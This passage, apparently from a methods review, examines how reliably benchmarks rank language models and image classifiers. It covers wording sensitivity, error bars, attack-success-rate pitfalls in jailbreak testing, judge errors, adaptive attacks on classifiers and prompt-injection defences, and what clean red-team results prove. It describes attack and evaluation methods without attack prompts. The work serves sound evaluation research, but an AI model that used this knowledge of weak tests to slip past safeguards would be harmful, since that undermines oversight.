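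Models with very different scores mostly keep their order when questions are reworded. Kendall's τ between the ranking on the benchmark's own wording and the ranking by average success over all wordings is between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark. The order is less stable among models with similar scores. Faghih and colleagues found 164 pairs of models whose accuracies differed by at most 3 points. In 40 of these pairs, the model with the higher accuracy had fewer questions that it answered correctly in every wording, and in 16 the difference was too large to put down to chance.

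They also looked at 118 pairs whose average success over all wordings differed by at most 2 points. In 53% of them, one model ranked higher when a single success in five wordings was enough, and the other when all five had to succeed. That sounds dramatic, but much of it follows from the arithmetic. If a model answers a share *a* of a question's wordings correctly, then with two tries

chance of at least one success + chance of two successes = [1 − (1 − *a*)²] + *a*² = 2*a*

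Two models with exactly the same average must therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures, unless they tie on both. The size of the gaps is better evidence. In eight pairs, both gaps were larger than 2 points and statistically clear. The largest case was on MMLU, where LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 10.0 points below its predecessor, LLaMA-3 8B, when all five wordings had to succeed, and 9.3 points above it when one was enough, so the new version was an improvement only if the user could try again.

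A change to a single model can have a similar effect. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MMLU, thinking lowered average accuracy by only 3.0 points. But the models answered more of the wordings correctly for 25% of the questions and fewer for 32%, and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 6.2 points while the share correct in every wording fell by 4.4.

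### Changing the instructions for the whole test

If a tester rewords each question separately, some questions get easier and others harder, and much of this averages out over a benchmark. But changing the instructions that come before every question can make them all easier or all harder.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested 15 small open models on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a science test with four answer options. They used 32 configurations, combining four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the options, and either zero or two solved examples before the question.

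They first asked how well one configuration shows which questions a model finds hard. Their measure is reliability, the share of the differences between questions that comes from the questions themselves and not from the configuration. It was at most 0.65 for every model. On three other benchmarks it was at most 0.62 for one configuration, while the average of all 32 reached at least 0.91 in the 24 cases where a single configuration had managed 0.2 or more. A standard formula relates the two:

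ρ<sub>*K*</sub> = *K*ρ₁ ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of one configuration and ρ<sub>*K*</sub> is the reliability of the average of *K* configurations. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes five configurations if ρ₁ is 0.65 and 21 if ρ₁ is 0.30.

Li and Ni found a comparable problem with image classifiers. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer each time it sees a picture, but retraining it from a different random start changes which pictures seem hard. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, two common measures of a picture's difficulty had reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.84 when computed from one training run.

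Low reliability on single questions is a serious problem for anyone studying which questions a model failed. It matters less for ranking models, because the average over 2,365 questions is much steadier than the result on any one of them. Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of models across the four benchmarks, and in 221 of them the same model was clearly ahead both with and without examples. ARC-Easy accounted for 93 of these pairs. When Li and Ni later wrote four new wordings of the instructions, the order changed in one of the 93.

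In 16 pairs, however, the two solved examples reversed a clear lead. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B was 3.8 points ahead of Qwen2-1.5B without examples and 16.6 points behind with them. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead and hides the reversal.

Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of the 16 reversals, so they are not 16 independent pieces of evidence that rankings are fragile. Its trouble on ARC-Easy came largely from having the examples in the same message as the question. When Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns of the conversation instead, the model's accuracy with examples rose from 67% to 89%. The original result would mislead a buyer whose software presents examples as earlier turns.

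Li and Ni also compared each model with itself, splitting the 16 combinations of wording and order into two halves and comparing the results, so any winner was false. When they averaged the results with and without examples, they found a winner in 18.7% of these trials. When they required the same clear winner in both settings, the figure fell to 3.6%. Two developers who each test their own model with their own instructions also risk finding a false winner, and adding more questions doesn't remove that risk.

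### Easy questions, right every time

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that combines repeats with variants of the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On the main score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total.

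The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a spread of about 12 points instead of 2. The strict score can therefore separate models whose ordinary scores are all close to 100%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, passing 92.4% of the families. It got 97.8% of single answers right, according to Faisal. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. In that respect it is closer to the steady model than to the erratic one.

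The order of models on Humanity's First Exam differs from rankings of general capability. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a combined index of capability tests. But Claude Fable 5.2 reached only 73.7% on the exam's strict score (Faisal). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 60 points on the index, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, has 57. On the exam, Sol came second, ahead of another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, 2026), while Carbon scored 80.5%.

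GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon took the first three places, in the same order, both when models had to answer consistently and when only a single try counted. The top of the ranking therefore seems to differ from the capability index mainly because of the kind of question, not the demand for consistency. More than half of the exam's questions include a picture, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. The results on the text questions are more relevant to a buyer who needs a model for written contracts.

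The choice of questions may also have influenced the models' ranking. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Two of those models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, this filter could slightly favour OpenAI. It cannot have favoured Google DeepMind's own models over OpenAI's in the same way.

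The questions are fairly easy for people. Faisal reports that at least three of four independent raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. Most people would probably fail some families of questions too if they had to give 16 correct answers.

With only 136 families, the strict scores have wide margins of error. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that DeepMind calculates its margins by resampling whole families, which is right because the four questions in a family are not independent. A rough calculation that treats each family as passed or failed gives a margin of about 8 points for the 11.9-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 10 points for the 6.8-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Only the first gap is larger than its margin.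 These calculations treat the two models' results as unrelated, and comparing the models family by family could narrow the margins.

### Error bars for the gap between two models

The gain from pairing is easiest to see with a single try per question. Suppose model A answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 77%. If each model had its own random set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap, meaning its typical error due to chance, would be

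√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,000 + 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 1,000) = 1.8 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.6 points, so a lead of 3 points could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, and most of these do not help to separate them, because both models got them right or both got them wrong. Suppose only A was right on 60 questions and only B was right on 30. The paired standard error uses just the disagreements:

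√((0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03²) ÷ 1,000) = 0.94 percentage points

With pairing, the margin of error is about 1.9 points and A's lead is clear. Without it, the tester would need nearly four times as many questions to get the same margin. Pairing requires no extra testing, but the tester must have each model's answer to each question, and many published comparisons leave these out.

The gain from pairing depends on how often the models fail the same questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 34% of the questions instead of 9%, and pairing would not narrow the margin of error.

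Repeating questions reduces only the error caused by chance variation between tries. With 100 questions, the erratic model's score has a standard error of 4.0 points after one try at each and 1.8 points after five. The steady model's standard error is 4.0 points either way, because all the uncertainty comes from which questions the tester chose. If the tester can collect 500 answers and has enough questions, asking 500 questions once each gives a standard error of 1.8 points for both models. New questions are therefore better than repeats for comparing average accuracy, though repeats are useful for measuring consistency.

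Neither protects against an unlucky choice of instructions. Suppose the gap between A and B typically varies by 2 points (one standard deviation) from one wording of the instructions to another. With a single wording, this adds a margin of 3.9 points, however many questions the test has. Combined with the paired margin of 1.9 points, the total is 4.3, so A's lead of 3 points is no longer clear. With four wordings, the total falls to about 2.7 and the lead is clear again, provided both models get the same four wordings and these are typical of what users would write.

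A test can use several wordings of its questions without needing more answers. Faghih and colleagues simulated a test that puts two wordings of half the questions to a model, which takes as many answers as one wording of every question. They estimated the model's average success and the share of questions it got right in both wordings. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, each estimate was within 5 points of the value from the full data at least 95% of the time, for every model. On TruthfulQA, which has 471 questions, the estimated share right in both wordings was this precise for only about half of the models. An error of up to 5 points is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but too large to confirm a 3-point lead.

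The margins must also be wider when a tester compares many models, because some pairs will show a gap by luck. Li and Ni compared 105 pairs in two settings on ARC-Easy. They needed margins of 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96 to keep the chance of any false claim near 5%. The paired margin for A and B would then be 3.3 points, so a lead that is clear when only those two are compared would not be clear in a table of 15 models.

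Measuring very rare failures takes far more runs. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries without a failure. To show the same for once in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call testing on this scale prohibitive. They found that capable models' failures on some mathematics problems with adjustable numbers were systematic, not random. By concentrating on the versions most likely to cause a failure, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling. If two models fail on different versions, a fair comparison has to look for the ones that cause each model to fail.

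## Comparing resistance to attack

An attacker looks for inputs that make a system fail, so the result of an attack test depends on both the system and how hard the tester looked. For language models, testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge considers achieved. A typical goal is to make a chatbot answer a specific forbidden request. If the judge decides that the attacks worked on 30 of 100 such requests, the rate is 30%, whether the tester made 100 attempts or 100,000.

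### Two conditions for a fair comparison

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain why many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. They give the example of judging a new drug by comparing the two-year survival rate of patients who take it with the three-year survival rate of other patients. For a comparison to be sound, they say, the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate it accurately (measurement validity). If either condition fails, a larger test doesn't fix the comparison and only makes the misleading difference look more certain.

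To check the first condition, a reader has to know what counts as a success, which requests the test is meant to represent and what the attacker could do. Chouldechova and colleagues say that publications often leave this unclear. In one of their examples, an earlier study reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, while an older method succeeded on 31%. But the new method produced 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the older method produced only one. A comparison of two chatbots has the same fault if one faced more attempts than the other.

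### The number of tries

If every try at a request has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The system is no weaker on the last try than on the first, but a tester who counts the attack as successful if any try works will report 98% instead of 1%.

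The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system A has a 5% chance of failing on each try at any request, while system B always fails on 20% of requests and never on the rest.

| Tries per request | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate of A (%) | 5 | 19 | 23 | 40 | 92 |
| Attack success rate of B (%) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A looks safer when attackers get up to four tries per request, and B looks safer when they get five or more. A company that suspends an account after three forbidden requests would have reason to prefer A. If attackers can keep trying, for instance because anyone can download the model, B resists far more of the requests.

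*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how consistently an attack works by counting a request only if every try succeeds. By that measure, A's rate would fall towards zero as the number of tries increased, while B's would stay at 20%.

Changing a real model's settings can shift it from one pattern towards the other. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 requests to two sizes of Llama 2 under 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses words, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except under the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it also gave a small chance of success to requests that previously had almost none, and a small chance on each try adds up to a large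 chance over 49 tries.

Much of an attack method's apparent success may come from repeated tries. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods allowed about 50 tries for each method but only one for the unaltered requests used as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 tries as well, 83% of them succeeded against the smaller Llama 2 model. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the original baseline was clearly too weak.

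In an experiment reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attack methods. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the first method succeeded on 64% of 50 requests and the second on 32%. When the researchers limited both methods to five responses per request, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. They also changed how the first method arranged its tries, so the number of responses alone may not explain the whole change. Even with equal numbers of responses, one method may need much more computing power per response. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success rates at several budgets where possible, which would let readers see where two lines cross, as they do for A and B.

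### Errors by the judge

Even if two systems face the same requests and the same number of tries, the judge may treat their responses differently. Let α be the share of responses that are truly failures. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly counts as failures. With one response per request, the attack success rate that a tester should expect to see is

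E(rate) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each actually fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The figures below fit their example.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Real failures recognised (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Safe responses wrongly counted (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
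| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

D appears 14 points less safe than C, although the two are equally safe, because the judge misses more of C's failures and raises more false alarms about D. Neither checking that the judge is equally accurate on both systems nor adding more requests would reveal the problem.

A tester who knows both error rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation for α:

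α = (rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 50% for C and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 50% for D. The correction requires people to check a sample of each system's responses, including some that the judge passed as safe. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system, which studies rarely do.

In one reported case, the choice of judge changed which of two older Anthropic models appeared more resistant to attack. With a judge that followed fixed rules, the measured attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

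The order of models does not always depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three small models with three automatic judges. One judge counted every response that contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model with written criteria. Averaging their results over the eight methods gives these rates:

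| Average attack success rate (%) | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 86.8 | 73.5 | 44.8 |
| Trained classifier | 27.5 | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| Language model | 47.3 | 23.3 | 10.0 |

Vicuna was the easiest model to attack and Llama 2 the hardest under all three judges. But the attack success rates differed greatly between judges, so a rate from one judge can't be meaningfully compared with a rate from another.

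The attack methods did change rank. One method ranked first of the eight when success was judged with the list of refusal phrases, at 96.0%, and last when it was judged with the language model, at 2.7%. The researchers read this method's 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely restated the request, which the phrase list counts as a success because it contains no refusal. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their language-model judge against independent human labels, and they claim no statistical significance for any of these differences.

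Automatic judges can be poor at the harder cases they are needed for. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four models. In samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right little more than half the time on average, which is barely better than guessing. Their accuracy also varied from model to model, so at least one of their two error rates must have varied too, as in the example where C and D looked different. On unaltered requests, one judge was right about 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of those from a Gemma model. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement among them does not ensure that a label is correct.

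In the study, people labelled only responses that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the study's accuracy figures are too low for attack tests as a whole. But an attack success rate counts these flagged responses as successes. On one model, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

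False alarms also accumulate with repeated tries. Suppose a perfectly safe model answers each request 100 times, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. If the judge's mistakes are independent, about 63% of the requests will have at least one flagged response (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), and the tester will report that figure as the attack success rate.

Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests once, and none of the three judges recorded a success. After 100 tries per request, the success rate was 100% according to the phrase list, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the language model. One researcher read the responses and, using an informal standard, put the rate at roughly 42%. Repetition therefore uncovered real failures, but the phrase list counted more than twice as many as the researcher did.

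### Test requests that are not harmful

The second condition also fails if a system can answer the test's "harmful" requests without doing any harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that researchers in an earlier study had written to violate large AI companies' usage policies. The tested models had complied with 31% to 52% of these requests before any attack, and with 80% or more in some categories. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was for an explanation of how adult websites' paid subscriptions work.

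The earlier study also reported success rates above 80% for political requests to two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case and clearly not in two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it.

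Harmless requests in an attack test can make a worse model rank as safer than a better one. Suppose that 20 of a test's 100 requests are harmless, and that the test counts every answer as a successful attack. A model that refuses all 80 harmful requests and answers the 20 harmless ones gets an attack success rate of 20%. A model that refuses the harmless requests but answers 15 of the harmful ones gets 15%, so it ranks as safer.

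Comparisons between subjects have a similar weakness. A chatbot may have a higher attack success rate on fraud than on hate speech only because the fraud requests were easier to get answered. Test designers have no agreed way to make requests in different subjects equally difficult.

### What happened when researchers re-tested image classifiers

Testers fix a static attack in advance and adjust an adaptive attack to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient.

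Tests of image classifiers usually limit how far an attacker may change a picture. On CIFAR-10, a common limit is 8/255, meaning that each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right under every change within the limit. Nobody can check every change for a large network, so testers run attacks and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the model misclassify some of those pictures. One model may therefore score higher than another because it was tested with a weaker attack.

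In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack. A model fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds. On 49 published models with defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported in every case but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and more than 30 for eight. In the one exception, the developers had used an attack that needed far more computation, and the two results differed by 0.03 points.

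Among the 25 models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, the top-ranked models changed places with models far below them. The ranking would not have changed if the reported scores had all been too high by the same amount.

| Model | Reported robust accuracy (%) | With AutoAttack (%) | Reported rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reported score | 68.7 | 36.5 | 1 | 17 |
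| Second highest | 66.9 | 26.9 | 2 | 22 |
| Third highest | 62.5 | 59.5 | 3 | 1 |
| An older model, from 2018 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 17 | 10 |

The second model had seemed to be 20 points ahead of the 2018 one but turned out to be 17 points behind. The published figures depended on the developers' attacks as much as on their models.

AutoAttack calculates new changes for each picture, but it follows the same procedure for every model, so it is not fully adaptive. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence. In the same year, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen defences and built an attack for each. The researchers chose the defences before they knew the results and published all thirteen evaluations. Many of the defences failed even though their developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The researchers conclude only that the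 original tests had not established how robust the defences were, not that the defences are worthless.

### RobustBench and its choice of threat

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They test each model independently of its developers and, for each set of pictures, fix how much an attack may change a picture. They exclude three kinds of classifier, including those that answer partly at random, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they are not robust. They acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer a reliable ranking of fewer models to an unreliable ranking of all.

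One entry shows why they still ask for adaptive tests. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. The results of the four attacks formed an unusual pattern, which suggested that the test was still too weak for this model, and a simple adaptive attack reduced accuracy further, to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when it detects this pattern. The leaderboard also shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. This makes the figures more accurate, but a model that outsiders have attacked many times may look worse than an equally robust one that nobody has examined closely.

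AutoAttack was still the standard tool for testing resistance to attack in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for leaving out ordinary models. Without them, a reader cannot see how much a defence reduces standard accuracy, and the reduction is still substantial.

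Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They argue that the attacks RobustBench assumes, with changes of up to 8/255, are unrealistically strong because software can easily detect the changes. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled their undefended classifier on every picture, but only 0.3% of the altered pictures got through once a simple detector was added. Two other attacks also fooled the classifier every time, and 41% and 47% of their pictures escaped the same detector. AutoAttack's changes were generally easier to detect in larger pictures, so results on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

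The detector succeeded in a static test, against standard attacks that took no account of it. An attacker who knew about it might do better. The experiment still shows that the most harmful attack on a classifier alone need not be the most harmful one on a complete system. Croce and colleagues warn that a high rank on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in real use, where attackers may make other kinds of changes.

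*Auto-ART* (2026) estimated how much robustness scores depend on considering only one kind of change. For ten of the leaderboard's models, counting the worst result over several kinds lowered the score by an average of 23.5 points. The drop was similar for all ten, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. This suggests that considering only one kind of change makes every defended model look much more robust than it is, but misleads about their ranking mainly where scores are close. The first and fifth of the ten listed models are less than three points apart.

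AutoAttack is also of little use for comparing ordinary classifiers, because a test that almost every model fails cannot rank them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all of these classifiers fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it used weaker attacks for that reason.

### Adaptive tests of language models

Developers of defences for language models have repeated some of this history. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, notes that many academic evaluations rely on non-adaptive attacks, which can make a defence look more secure than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers completely or substantially broke 12 well-known defences using adaptive attacks, including some carried out by people.

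He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared static and adaptive attacks on AI agents that read outside material, such as web pages, where an attacker can plant instructions. For each of seven defences, they took the success rates of the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack, then averaged each across the defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher than the static one. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences with the lowest static rates, so a buyer who chose by the static figures could have picked a poor defence.

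The size of the rise is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of test cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks required so many resources that they ran them on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Static attacks might also have succeeded more often on those 40 cases than on all 420. Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 would show how much of the rise comes from adaptation. With so few cases, a rate of 50% for a single defence also has a margin of error of about 15 points. He and colleagues were also presenting their own defence, so they had an interest in showing that existing ones fail. Their result nevertheless fits what happened with image classifiers, where Croce and Hein compared most models on complete test sets.

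Adaptive tests are harder to keep equal across systems than static tests. A static test uses the same attacks on every system, but a developer can train a system to resist those attacks. An adaptive test uses different attacks on each system, and a tester who spends a week on one and an afternoon on another will probably find more failures in the first. Testers can use the same number of attempts, the same computing power and equally skilled attackers on each system, and report how the attack success rate grows with effort. Even then, a defence may do well only because the testers are unfamiliar with its design.

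### What a test without failures can show

Some tests end without a successful attack. To assess how strongly such a result supports robustness, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance of seeing no failures as (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the system's true failure rate and *n* is the number of independent requests in the test.

| Chance of a clean result (%) | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests |
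|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate 1% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| True failure rate 0.1% | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| True failure rate 0.01% | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 |

AdvBench, a common test of chatbots' safeguards, has 520 requests. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

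A developer whose system has no failures in 520 requests could fairly claim a failure rate of at most 0.57%, or about one in 174. But a system that fails once in 1,000 requests would get the same result 59% of the time, and at that rate a chatbot with millions of users would fail thousands of times.

Two systems that both complete a test without a failure may not be equally robust. If one fails on 0.1% of requests and the other on 0.01%, there is a 56% chance that neither will fail in a test of 520 requests each. Detecting a difference between two systems' failure rates takes more requests than setting an upper limit on one system's rate. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,700 requests per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 520 requests per system, the chance is 23%.

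Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Suppose a system fails on either 1% or 0.5% of requests. Seeing no failures in 520 requests is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so that result is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is weak evidence. For the rarest failures, even 100,000 requests would be too few to tell which rate is correct.

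These calculations assume independent requests, but test designers often write many variations on a few patterns. If the requests come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests give about as much information as 274 independent ones. A judge that misses failures also weakens the result. If it detects only 76% of them, as with system C, the upper limit on the failure rate after 520 requests with no recorded failures rises from 0.57% to about 0.76%.

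Failure rates also depend on whether requests or responses are counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported four harmful cases in 328 requests, a failure rate of 1.2% per request. But the company had collected five responses to each request, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so they cannot calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

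The upper limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the requests in AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the messages. Most of the messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attackers. Even so, a test with no failures sets no limit on failures in use unless the tester has reason to believe that attackers will make similar requests.

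An adaptive test can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list, but testers must count its trials differently. If an expert makes 100 attempts, each based on the outcome of the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. The value of a failed campaign depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If it would succeed 90% of the time against the unsafe model and 10% against the acceptable one, a single failure is nine times as likely with the acceptable model (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If it would succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable model, the failure is only 1.5 times as likely (0.15 ÷ 0.1). Testers can measure the success rate against an unsafe model by running the campaign on a reference model that they know to be unsafe. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their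 attacks succeed against them.

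## Leaderboard records: saturation and selective submission

Leaderboards record the scores of many models over months or years. These records show whether a benchmark can still separate the best models, and they give clues about how developers choose what to submit.

### Measuring saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart, because their scores crowd near its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 text benchmarks for language models, using the scores of the top five models on each. Their saturation index, *S*, compares the gap between first and fifth place with the gap's standard error (SE):

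*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models. *S* is 1 if the two are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when *S* is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

The standard error depends on the number of questions, *n*:

SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] ÷ *n*<sub>eff</sub>)

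By default, the effective sample size *n*<sub>eff</sub> is the square root of the number of questions *n*, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 93%. With the default, the standard error is 6.0 points and *S* is about 0.89, which is high. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.1 points and *S* is about 0.03, which is low. The same thing happens with real benchmarks. The third column below gives the published values for five benchmarks, and the fourth gives the values recalculated with the full sample.

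| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth (points) | *S*, default | *S*, full sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

When Akhtar and colleagues used the full sample, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order changed much less (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but any count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the chosen sample size.

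The categories don't suit the full sample, so it isn't simply the correct choice. If five equally good models took a test, chance alone would put the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth on average. That corresponds to an *S* of about 0.07, so a test that couldn't separate the models at all would typically count as having low saturation. Neither version uses the fact that all the models answered the same questions, though doing so usually narrows the error on a gap.

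### What predicts it

With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Some common precautions seemed to make no difference. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only four of them, too few to rule out a benefit. Saturation also varied little with whether models chose from listed answers or wrote their own, or with whether the questions followed a template. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

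In a regression that included all these factors, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions comes partly from how the index is defined. Top scores of 95% and 93% give an *S* of 0.97 with 100 questions, 0.89 with 1,000 and 0.70 with 10,000.

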